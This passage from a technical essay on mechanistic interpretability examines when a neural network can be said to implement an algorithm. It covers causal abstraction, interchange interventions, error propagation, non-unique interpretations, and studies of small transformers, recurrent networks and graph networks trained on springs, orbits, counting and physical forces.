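An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if one can sort the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group of leftovers that the algorithm ignores. Each variable's group also needs a map from its activations to the variable's values. These maps together form a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and they determine a matching translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The requirement is that

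τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. For example, take network A on the input (2, 3, 4) and set its unit to the activation that represents 7. Running the network and translating the result gives s = 7 and y = 28. Translating the intervention first gives "set s to 7", and running the algorithm then also gives y = 28. When the two routes always agree, mathematicians say that they commute.

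This definition assigns whole neurons to variables, so it fails when a quantity lies along a direction that spans several neurons. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, before assigning variables. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of such changes that the researcher states, if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some change in that class.

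### Six conditions

Three conditions follow directly from the two statements about the part:

1. Inputs with equal values of h(x) are interchangeable.
2. A swapped value combines correctly with new remaining inputs.
3. No route from x to the output bypasses the part.

Three more are needed because the statements are otherwise too easy to satisfy:

4. The readout or alignment map is simple, fixed in advance and valid on held-out inputs.
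5. Rival choices of h and g fail the same tests.
6. The claim states the range of inputs it covers.

### Equal values must be interchangeable

If two inputs have the same h(x), swapping the part's activation between them must leave the output unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* contains an example that fails this test. Its network finds the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂ with three hidden units:

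h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and outputs half their sum. For 3 and 1 this is (2 + 0 + 4)/2 = 3. The paper merges the first two units into a yes-or-no variable, "x₁ is at least x₂", and describes the output as x₁ if the answer is yes and x₂ if it is no.

That description is right on every ordinary input, but it fails when the donor is 6 and 1, where h₁ is 5. The answer is yes on both inputs, so the swap should change nothing, yet the output rises from 3 to (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The paper presents the yes-or-no algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but the algorithm does not meet the paper's own definition of one. The two units carry the size of the difference, and the algorithm that meets the definition is (x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|)/2.

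We can check part of this condition without inspecting the network. If g receives only h(x) and r, two inputs with the same h(x) and the same r must have the same answer. For the task (a + b)c, this rules out h(a, b) = ab. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both have a product of 6, but with c = 4 the answers are 20 and 28, so a network that solves the task must use more information about a and b than their product.

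Each set of hidden activations must also correspond to only one value of the intermediate quantity. Network B's two hidden units can hold the same values for different sums, so no readout of them can return the sum. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that an alignment fails when this happens.

### New remaining inputs

A unit with no effect on the output passes every interchangeability test, so the swaps must also include different values of h(x) and r. The three-prediction swap described earlier does this by giving the donor a different c.

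The swaps should also produce combinations that did not occur in training. If A's last step were a memorised table of answers for every pair of s and c in the training data, swaps that recreate those pairs would all succeed, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network multiplies s and c. Swaps that produce new pairs would reveal the table, because it has no answers for them.

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) ran this kind of test on language models that look up entries in small tables of people. In their example, the donor prompt asks for the job of the first person, Alice, which is "doctor". The recipient prompt has a different table and asks for Bob's city. After the researchers copied the donor's intermediate state into the recipient, the model answered "Lima", which is Alice's city in the recipient's table. The copied state therefore specified which record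 to read, and the recipient supplied the field and the value. This happened in every case on Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B and in 83% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, and the donor's field never carried over.

Chen and colleagues also learned a map for these references using only questions about cities. When they used this map to install references, the models retrieved jobs, ages and values, which had not been used in the fitting, with 79 to 98% accuracy. This is good evidence that the later step is a general lookup, at least for tables of this kind.

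### Routes around the unit

The right-hand side of the swap statement does not contain x, so a and b must not affect the output once the unit is fixed. Suppose a network C computes both sc and ac + bc and outputs their average. C always answers correctly, and its unit s always equals a + b. But on the base (2, 3, 4), swapping in a sum of 7 gives (28 + 20)/2 = 24 instead of 28, because the ac + bc term still uses the original a and b.

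Chen and colleagues checked that their interventions could detect when a network completely bypasses the intermediate state under test. They built two transformers with identical behaviour, each applying two operations in turn. The later step read that state in the first network and a duplicate of it in the second. Changing the state produced the predicted result in all 64 cases in the first network and in none of the 64 in the second.

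Swapping the unit alone can miss the influence of other units on the output. Suppose network A had two more units that both copied a, and the last step added the first copy and subtracted the second. The copies would cancel on every ordinary input and in every swap of s, so the IIA would be 100%. But changing only one copy would change the output, so the output depends on both units, even though they are irrelevant under the interpretation.

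Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, measured how much this omission matters. They collected ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. They also created wrong explanations for each system, then tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish them from the correct ones. Measures that compare outputs, correlations or representations could not do this reliably. In six experiments designed around specific faults, IIA detected two. Two versions of a broader causal measure missed two faults when they left the unmapped variables alone, but detected all six when they also disturbed those variables.

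IIA's second weakness is that it checks only the output. In an algorithm with several steps, an intermediate variable can take the wrong value after a swap without changing the final answer. Méloux and colleagues therefore also compare the intermediate variables.

However, disturbing the leftovers can make a correct explanation look worse. This happened in one of the six experiments by Méloux and colleagues, where the random noise they used for continuous variables sometimes pushed the system into states it never normally reaches. The two cancelling copies in network A raise the same difficulty. They don't matter for understanding how the network normally gets its answers, but they do matter to someone who plans to delete every unit outside the explanation. Replacing all the leftovers at once with their values from a single other input would keep the copies equal, so this method can test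 normal operation without creating an artificial fault.

### Fixing the map and the range

Both statements depend on the readout π, so a researcher who can choose π freely can make both true. The philosophers Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, the claim that a system implements a computation becomes trivial. Sutter and colleagues proved a counterpart for neural networks in their theorem on unrestricted maps. The broader measure does not solve the problem, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, because a sufficiently contrived map can still pass.

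Each of the three restrictions on the map blocks a different way to cheat: computing the sum in the map itself, trying more flexible maps until one works, and memorising which activation goes with which sum.

The claim should also state the range of inputs it covers. If a network works like A only when c is positive, "add, then multiply" is true as long as the claim covers only positive c. Over a wide range, exceptions can be rare and hard to find. If an interpretation is wrong on a share p of randomly chosen swaps, the chance that n swaps all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. It takes 299 swaps to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of them, and about 3/p swaps in general.

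Méloux and colleagues confirmed this scaling on compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their wrong explanation differed from the right one only when the first number was the smallest, which is less common in longer lists. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to list length, at about 2.5 per item, regardless of the transformer's size. A researcher who suspects a particular exception can test it directly, which is much more efficient than random sampling.

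### How errors pass from one step to the next

Trained networks rarely compute anything exactly. Suppose that the parts compute ĥ and ĝ instead of h and g, that ĥ is off by at most e₁ and ĝ by at most e₂, and that g changes at most L times as fast as its input:

|g(s, r) − g(s′, r)| ≤ L|s − s′|.

The error in the output splits into the error that the second part makes and the error that it inherits:

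|ĝ(ĥ(x), r) − g(h(x), r)| ≤ |ĝ(ĥ(x), r) − g(ĥ(x), r)| + |g(ĥ(x), r) − g(h(x), r)| ≤ e₂ + L·e₁.

In network A, g multiplies the sum by c, so L = 10 if the largest value of c is 10. If the stored sum is off by up to 0.1 and the multiplication adds an error of up to 0.5, the answer is off by at most 10 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The error can reach this limit on the input (2, 3, 10), where a stored sum of 5.1 gives a product of 51, and the multiplication error raises the final answer to 51.5 instead of 50.

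The same formula shows how accurate each part has to be. If the answers are whole numbers and the network rounds its output, the total error must stay below 0.5. When c = 10, an error of 0.03 in the sum becomes 0.3, and an error of 0.1 in the multiplication brings the total to at most 0.4, which is small enough. A high R² doesn't guarantee this accuracy. When a and b range from 1 to 9, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of about 0.37 in the sum, which becomes 3.7 when multiplied by c = 10.

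The bound holds only if e₂ describes the second part's error on the values it actually receives. It would fail for a multiplier that is accurate for whole-number sums but erratic at 5.1. Chen and colleagues' results show that this matters in practice. For numerical records on Qwen2.5-14B, they fitted one rule for selecting a record and another for loading its value. Each rule worked on every test when run separately. When the second rule used the reference predicted by the first instead of the model's own, the chain recovered only 82% of the possible improvement over a baseline.

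For a yes-or-no quantity such as a carry, the bound must use error rates instead of error sizes, because g can jump when its input changes and no finite L applies. If the first part gives the wrong value on at most 5% of inputs, and the second part makes a mistake on at most 3% of the values it receives, the output is wrong on at most 8% of inputs.

Accurate answers do not show that the parts are accurate, since errors can cancel. For example, if a unit holds s + 1 and the next step subtracts 1 before multiplying, the answers are still correct. The readout can correct for this constant shift, but an error that varies with a or b could also cancel through another route, as in network C. The parts therefore have to be tested separately.

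### Several algorithms for one network

Even an interpretation that passes every causal test may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and others, shows this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each subnetwork's neurons could be consistently labeled as logic gates in about 536 ways. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms and found that both aligned perfectly with the network, in 159 ways in total.

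Many interpretations can fit the same neuron, partly because the label depends on which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If everything above 0 counts as "true", the neuron computes OR, and if only 2 counts, it computes AND. Both labels fit the activations on every input.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

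These counts probably overstate the difficulty for a quantity like a sum. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the added noise, so there are few cases where competing explanations could make different predictions. Many of the alternatives also place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A sum from 2 to 18, combined with ten values of c, provides far more cases that could rule out a wrong explanation. But the paper also found thousands of valid subnetworks in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to XOR, and nobody has shown that it disappears in language models.

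Extra assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) searches for an abstraction without starting from a hypothesis, which normally leaves many equivalent solutions. But if the system's causal graph has a simple structure known as low rank, the graph that best explains the observations is likely to be unique. This result does not establish whether a trained network has that structure.

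How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions. But the claim that a particular unit carries a + b would be undermined by an equally good interpretation in which the unit holds something else. Simple relabelling would not undermine it, since a unit that holds 2(a + b) carries the same information. Beyond relabelling, the evidence can favor an interpretation only over the alternatives that were tested, and alternatives can take unfamiliar forms. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers in the 1990s explained recurrent networks as machines that move between a finite set of states, with no circuit of connected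 parts.

### Description length as a tie-breaker

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose to choose among faithful interpretations by their length. They separate a network's syntax, meaning its parts and the connections between them, from its semantics, the functions that the parts compute. Their definition of a compositional interpretation has two mappings, one that assigns an explanation to each part in the diagram (I_S) and one that assigns an explanation to each function (I_C). If ⟦f⟧ is the function that part f computes, the two must agree:

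I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧).

In network A, the diagram's label for the hidden unit, "adds a and b", has to match the description of what the unit does. The same label would fail this condition for network B's first unit, which multiplies a by c.

Gauderis and colleagues also require that someone could reconstruct each part's function from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε, because agreement alone would allow "a mathematical function" as an explanation of every part. They add that accurate reconstructions of the parts necessarily recover the behaviour of the whole, which is true when ε is zero. But with ε = 0.5 for both parts of network A and c up to 10, the answer could be off by 10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the tolerance should be tighter for parts whose errors later steps magnify.

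The preferred interpretation is the shortest one that meets the tolerance. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram and the function of each part, plus the number needed to relate those functions to human concepts. In a worked example, a small linear network classifies animals and their colours from 64 input features. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each part or connection takes 16.

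| Description of the network | Diagram | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Shared layer, then separate animal and colour parts | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same, with the colour part cut off from the shared layer | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest and separates the two tasks. But these totals leave out the bits needed to relate the parts to human concepts, which are unmeasured and depend on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues consider a more compact diagram a better explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to that unmeasured amount. They argue that compact descriptions tend to be understandable, but present this as a conjecture.

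The toy networks show why faithfulness must be checked before length. At 16 bits per element, the diagram for "add, then multiply" has two operations and five connections, so it takes 112 bits. The diagram for network B's own method has three operations and six connections, so it takes 144 bits. Choosing by length alone would select "add, then multiply" for both networks, although B does not work that way.

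The proposal differs from causal abstraction mainly in where it starts. Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that someone has already thought of, and Gauderis and colleagues object that this takes the hypothesis and the possible decompositions for granted. They would first search for a compact decomposition and then infer an algorithm from it. The two approaches can be combined, since measuring the reconstruction error under interventions makes the test causal. Measuring the error only on ordinary inputs would establish less than a swap does.

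Their disagreement with *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* is harder to resolve. In that paper's experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and the paper questions rejecting an entirely different account because it needs one more node. A 16-bit difference under a coding scheme the researcher chose seems a weak reason to believe one algorithm over another. Length is a more convincing reason to reject an interpretation padded with exceptions.

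Suppose network A's unit holds the right sum for every pair except (9, 9), where it holds 17. The algorithm "add, except that 9 plus 9 is 17" fits perfectly, while "add" fails on one of the 81 pairs. On a strict reading, the network implements the first algorithm. But only "add" lets us say that the unit misrepresents the sum on (9, 9) and that this is why the answer is wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that in such a case the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation, and may also predict better. A standard that accepts only a perfect fit would rule it out, so a claim that a network implements an algorithm has to state how much error is acceptable.

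### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without choosing an algorithm or stating what the interpretation is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To compare two networks, the test alters parts of one that do not matter for the task, which produces variants that should work the same way. It then checks whether that network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, based on how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time, and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer, the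 score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each, all at least 96% accurate. Networks based on sorting had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with those based on counting. On the Mary-and-John task, the averages were 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which matches earlier findings that the two families solve the task differently.

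Their theory explains when hidden states can stand in for algorithms. If two interpretations have implementations that differ by at most ε, the difference between the networks' hidden states is at most

(L + 1)ε + slack,

where L limits how strongly a change in the network's parts can change its hidden states, and the slack covers differences in output and imperfect linear structure. A larger difference is therefore evidence that the interpretations differ. Similar hidden states are weaker evidence that they agree, because the matching bound also depends on how many different networks can implement each interpretation.

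This approach could save a lot of work, since an explanation tested on a small model might carry over to a large one. But it relies on similarity between representations, which Méloux and colleagues found inadequate for validating an explanation. The conflict arises partly because Sun and Toneva have a different purpose, which is to compare networks rather than certify an algorithm. Their test can still mislead. Two networks might both add and then multiply, but if one stores the sum along a line and the other stores it around a circle, no linear map would turn the line into the circle. For language models, the test also used earlier studies to decide which parts did not matter, so it depends on the quality of the circuits found in those studies, even though it is meant to help researchers do without such circuits.

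## Complete tests in small trained models

Researchers can most easily extend a claim from encoding to use and composition in small networks trained on simple tasks, because they know the rule that produced the data, can calculate the intermediate quantity for every input, and can train dozens of networks to see whether a result repeats. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this in 2024 with transformers that predict points on a line and the motion of a spring. Other teams have made similar claims about networks that count or predict how bodies attract each other.

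### Four criteria for a method

To decide whether a transformer uses a method g with an intermediate I, Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria:

1. The hidden states encode I.
2. The model performs better when it encodes I better.
3. I explains almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. Changing I to I′ in the hidden states changes the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

They call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. Calling the third causal is generous, because checking it involves no intervention. Their reasoning is that a quantity the network doesn't use is unlikely to take up a whole hidden state.

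For the first criterion they designed the Taylor probe, which looks for any combination of powers of I that is linear in the hidden state h:

a₁I + a₂I² + … + aₙIⁿ ≈ w · h + v.

The coefficients on both sides are fitted to maximize the correlation between the two sides. Suppose a unit holds the square of a slope, and the slopes are spread evenly between −0.75 and 0.75. The unit has no correlation with the slope, so a linear probe scores zero, but a Taylor probe with n = 2 sets a₁ to zero and fits perfectly. However, the fit also determines which function of I is recovered, so a high score shows only that the state encodes some function of I. In this example, the slope's sign cannot be recovered from the unit.

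The reverse probe, used for the third criterion, predicts the hidden state from the quantity. For a slope w, it fits each coordinate as

hⱼ ≈ αⱼ + βⱼw + γⱼw².

A reverse probe's R² is the share of the hidden state's variance that w accounts for. Unlike an ordinary probe, it can't succeed by finding a direction along which the state barely varies. It also gives a hidden state for any chosen slope, so researchers can use it for interventions.

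### One slope in 25 transformers

The straight-line experiment used 5,000 series of 65 points, each series with its own slope. The 25 transformers had one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers. They also predicted well on slopes steeper than any in training.

The models that encoded the slope mostly did so linearly, though three showed signs of a quadratic encoding. Higher powers added nothing. For the second criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues followed five models as the models received more known pairs. In the best ones, prediction error and encoding error fell together. One would expect this if the models used w, but an unused copy of w could improve in the same way.

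The intervention replaced a hidden state with the one that the reverse probe predicts for a slope of 0.5. Dividing the model's output by the new x then showed which slope the model had applied. The intervention succeeded in 4 of the 25 models, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. Two of the partial successes were the quadratic cases, which produced both signs of the slope.

The four successes are good evidence because the new x differed between series, so an output of 0.5x throughout means the later layers multiplied the inserted slope by x and ignored the slope of the original pairs. A model that starts from the ratio of the two x values would not produce this output. The result supports encoding, use and much of composition, but for only one inserted slope. Repeating the intervention with many slopes would show whether the multiplication holds in general. The intervention did not establish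 full use of w in the other 21 models.

### Two claims of "if and only if"

Kantamneni and colleagues say that the third and fourth criteria hold "if and only if" the model uses the method. Network A, which adds before it multiplies, shows that this claim is too strong.

Let a, b and c range independently over the whole numbers from 1 to 10. A's hidden layer holds the sum s, with a variance of 16.5, and c, with a variance of 8.25, so s explains two thirds of the layer's total variance. If the network stored s/10 and multiplied by 10 later, it would give the same answers, but s would explain only 2%. A network can therefore depend entirely on a quantity and still fail the third criterion. Conversely, a hidden state that holds only I passes even if no later layer uses it.

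The fourth criterion can also reject a correct hypothesis. On the input (2, 3, 4), changing A's sum to 6 should give 6 × 4 = 24. But a reverse probe predicts the entire hidden layer from s, so it sets c to its average, 5.5, and the output is 6 × 5.5 = 33. The intervention fails even though the network was built to use s. This may explain some of the 16 failures, if the replaced state also held information the model needed, such as the new x. Changing the state only along the directions that carry w would avoid the problem. An intervention can also succeed through a dormant pathway, so the two criteria are better treated as evidence than as definitions.

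### Three ways to predict a spring

The main experiment concerns a mass on a spring, whose position x obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0,

where ẋ is the velocity, ẍ the acceleration, γ the damping and ω₀ the natural frequency. With zₙ for the position and velocity at step n, the equation becomes ż = **A**z, where the matrix **A** has the rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ). The transformer sees the earlier values of z, at intervals of Δt, and has to predict the next. The three candidate methods mentioned earlier do this as follows:

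| Method | Next position and velocity | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Σ αⱼzₙ₋ⱼ + Σ βⱼ**A**Δt zₙ₋ⱼ | **A**Δt |
| Taylor expansion | (1 + **A**Δt + (**A**Δt)²/2 + … + (**A**Δt)ᵏ/k!) zₙ | (**A**Δt)ʲ, tested with j = 3 |
| Matrix exponential | e^(**A**Δt) zₙ | e^(**A**Δt) |

The multistep method combines several states and their rates of change with fixed weights α and β, and can include the next state's rate of change. The matrix exponential is the Taylor expansion with infinitely many terms and is exact. Without damping, its rows are (cos θ, sin θ/ω₀) and (−ω₀ sin θ, cos θ), where θ = ω₀Δt.

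The difference matters most for long steps. Take ω₀ = 1 and a mass that starts at rest at x = 1. After a step of 1, the exact position is 0.54, and the Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.50. After a step of 3, the exact position is −0.99, and the same expansion gives −3.5. The training data included steps of up to a full period, about 6.3 in this example. A transformer that relied on a short expansion would often be badly wrong, which is evidence against the approximate methods even without looking inside the network.

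The researchers again trained 25 transformers, first on springs without damping and then on lightly damped ones that oscillate as they come to rest. The table gives the undamped score first, then the damped one.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoding | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| 2. Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
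| 3. Variance explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 4. Successful interventions | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

The rows measure different things. The scores for encoding and variance explained come from the best model, so they don't describe a typical one. The 0.72 is the fraction of models (18 of 25) that still predicted better than guessing after the researchers replaced a hidden state with its reconstruction from the matrix exponential.

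That replacement keeps the true value of the intermediate. It shows that the reconstructed part of the state is enough for a better-than-chance prediction, but it doesn't test whether a different value would produce a different output. To test this, the researchers changed Δt in a second intervention, rebuilt the hidden state to match, and checked whether the model predicted as if the time step had changed. They report results for two models, including the one that the multistep and Taylor intermediates explained best. The matrix exponential gave the best results in both, and changing ω₀ led to similar conclusions.

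### Why the rivals also looked encoded

A multistep score of 0.66 looks like respectable evidence until one calculates what a network that used only the matrix exponential would score. Fix the frequency, so that θ is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, as in the training data. Suppose that a hidden state holds the entries of e^(**A**Δt) and nothing else. It then contains cos θ and sin θ, while the multistep intermediate **A**Δt is proportional to θ. Over a full cycle, cos θ has no correlation with θ, but sin θ does:

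Cov(θ, sin θ) = −1, Var(θ) = π²/3 ≈ 3.29, Var(sin θ) = 0.5

R² = 1 / (3.29 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61.

A linear probe would therefore find **A**Δt with an R² of 0.61 in a network that never computes it. The experiment also varied the frequency, so the figures are close but not strictly comparable.

Kantamneni and colleagues made the same check by simulation. They generated synthetic hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and applied the first and third criteria to them. The multistep and Taylor intermediates scored nearly as high as they had in the real transformers, so their apparent encoding could be a by-product of the matrix exponential. This control is useful because it shows what each rival should score if the favoured hypothesis is true. It doesn't rule out that the transformers also used other methods, and the researchers leave that possibility open.

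The matrix exponential could itself be partly a by-product of a method that nobody listed. For an undamped spring, the positions also obey

xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos θ · xₙ − xₙ₋₁.

This method needs only 2 cos θ, which is twice an entry of the matrix exponential, and changing Δt would change its predictions too. A more specific intervention could distinguish the two methods. If a model multiplies the latest state by the matrix, raising the entry −ω₀ sin θ by 0.1 should raise the predicted velocity by 0.1 times the position and leave the predicted position unchanged. The study shows that the undamped models encode the matrix exponential well and gives good evidence that two of them use it. It is plausible that they multiply the state by the matrix, but the study did not test this.

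### What changes with damping

With damping, most of the evidence for all three methods disappears. The matrix exponential scored 0.54, 0.44 and 0.16 on the first three criteria and had no intervention score. Together, the three intermediates explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore warn against generalising from the undamped result.

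They suggest several explanations. The damped matrices have more varying entries to encode, and the motion dies away, so a model can predict late positions without much precision. The damped data also used much shorter time steps, at which approximate methods work well. Short steps also make the hypotheses harder to distinguish, because e^(**A**Δt) is then close to 1 + **A**Δt. Finally, the transformers may use a method outside the list.

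One candidate is the damped version of the recursion above, xₙ₊₁ = a₁xₙ + a₂xₙ₋₁, with constants that depend on the spring. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers to predict a damped spring's next position from its last two. Their basic model had a single attention head and no other route to the output, so its prediction was a weighted average of the two positions times one output weight. Attention weights are always positive, so the model's a₁ and a₂ must have the same sign. For a stiff spring, the correct values are about −0.44 and −0.98, and the model reproduced the motion. A softer spring needs a positive a₁ and a negative a₂, and the model failed to reproduce its natural frequency. A model with two heads, whose outputs can have opposite signs, succeeded.

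Duthé and colleagues stress that the limit applies to this stripped-down design, not to transformers in general. Their result does show that attention can carry out such a recursion, so a₁ and a₂ are intermediates to look for in the damped models. In the 2024 study, transformers trained only on springs that oscillate as they come to rest could, surprisingly, also predict heavily damped springs, which return without oscillating. Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared numerical method, but the two-term recursion holds for both kinds of spring and would explain the result equally well.

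### From springs to orbits

Liu, who co-wrote the spring study, later led the orbit study described earlier, which used only linear probes to compare rival intermediates. When the transformer received just the last two positions, Liu and colleagues recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999 and the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force.

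The spring study suggests how to read the 0.9s. Two successive positions nearly determine both the force and the ellipse, so a network that computes one is likely to carry much of the other. The contrast between the two settings is strong evidence about encoding. Without interventions, it can't show that the short-context model uses the force. A simple test would be to change the encoded force and watch the next position. For a planet of unit mass, the next position is approximately

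2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ + **F**Δt².

The time step was 0.2, so raising one component of the force by 0.5 should move the prediction by about 0.02 in that direction.

Liu and colleagues also suggest why the larger transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* did not learn Newton's law. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and a linear probe on the learned token vectors recovered the coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. A model that doesn't represent positions accurately can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them.

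### A running count, stored or recomputed

Counting tasks can test whether a network keeps an intermediate quantity from one step to the next. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks on sequences of between 1 and 20 items followed by a trigger token. The network has to produce the same number of response tokens and then stop, and no token in the sequence stands for a number.

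The study compared transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a single hidden state. One hypothesized program keeps a single count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and a variable for the current phase. Another keeps separate counts of items and responses and stops when they are equal. Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn which part of the state to swap, and scored a swap as correct only if the network produced every remaining token as predicted. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in percent, for the first program's count and the second program's item count.

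| Network and task | Single count, rotation | Count of items, rotation | Single count, linear map | Count of items, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, items and responses differ | 95 | 48 | 99 | 92 |
| LSTM, items and responses differ | 99 | 54 | 99 | 98 |
| GRU, same token for both | 37 | 25 | 99 | 97 |
| LSTM, same token for both | 96 | 86 | 99 | 98 |

When items and responses have different tokens, the rotation fits the single-count program clearly better. The more flexible linear map fits both programs because it can define one variable as a combination of others, and the single count is the difference between the other two. In the GRU that sees the same token in both phases, the linear map makes the count controllable, but Grant and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the network has a separate count variable.

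The result for different tokens is among the most complete in this area. The swaps mix the two phases, so a count taken while the donor is still showing items works in a base that is already responding. All information about earlier tokens has to pass through the hidden state, and a second copy of the count outside the swapped part would have made many swaps fail. This supports encoding, use and composition together, though only for numbers up to 20. Swaps failed more often for large counts and for large differences between donor and base, so the variable is not perfectly discrete.

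In an LSTM with 20 units, two individual neurons visibly followed the count, but swapping both produced the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time.

For the transformers, the researchers swapped the whole hidden state at the latest token, after the first of two layers. Suppose the base has five items and one response so far, leaving four responses to produce, while the donor has two items and one response, leaving one. After the swap, the network should produce one more response if the latest state stores the running count, but four more if the network recomputes the count from the earlier tokens. The transformers kept their original behaviour in 96.4% of cases, and in 94.9% when the training sequences contained filler tokens.

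This null result is not very informative on its own, because a swap at an irrelevant site would give the same result. A theoretical argument makes it more informative. To update a running count, a token needs the previous token's count, which a lower layer must already have computed. Each layer can therefore pass the count along by only one token, so two layers are far too few for a sequence of 20 items.

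There is also positive evidence for recomputation. The proposed program assigns 1 to each item and −1 to each response, and sums all the values again at every step. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the researchers added contributions of single tokens to the attention calculation, and the stopping point moved as predicted every time. In the two-layer models, swapping a token's value had an IIA of 80.0%. This rose to 93.5% in models trained with filler tokens, which suggests that the models trained without them relied partly on a token's position instead of counting.

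The recurrent networks and the transformers both solve the task with more than 99% accuracy, but only the recurrent networks keep a running count.

### Messages that match physical forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, read a law of nature from an intermediate quantity in graph networks, which treat each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection. One small network computes a message, a list of numbers, from the properties of two bodies. A second small network computes a body's acceleration from the sum of the messages that reach it and the body's own properties. In Newton's mechanics, forces between pairs also add up, and dividing the total by the mass gives the acceleration. Training supervised only the accelerations, so the messages did not have to be forces.

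The size of the messages affected whether they represented the true forces. The table shows how well the true forces explain the most variable parts of the messages (R²), with the prediction error in brackets. The penalty pushes the numbers in a message towards zero.

| Simulated force | 100 numbers | 2 or 3 numbers | 100 numbers with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.03 (0.047) | 1.00 (0.046) | 1.00 (0.045) |
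| Gravity, three dimensions | 0.00 (4.0) | 0.99 (3.6) | 0.98 (3.4) |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | 0.01 (1.2) | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.00 (0.94) |

The networks with unrestricted messages made about equally good predictions for springs, although their most variable message components were almost unrelated to the force. For charges in three dimensions, the network that predicted best had messages that failed the test completely.

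Cranmer and colleagues explain why small messages should match. Suppose the second network, φ, is right for any number of bodies, and ignore mass. With one neighbour, φ turns the message **e** into the force **f**, so **f** = φ(**e**). With several neighbours, the forces add up, so

φ(**e**₁ + **e**₂ + …) = φ(**e**₁) + φ(**e**₂) + ….

A function with this property is linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force, φ can be inverted, so the message must be a linear transformation of the force.

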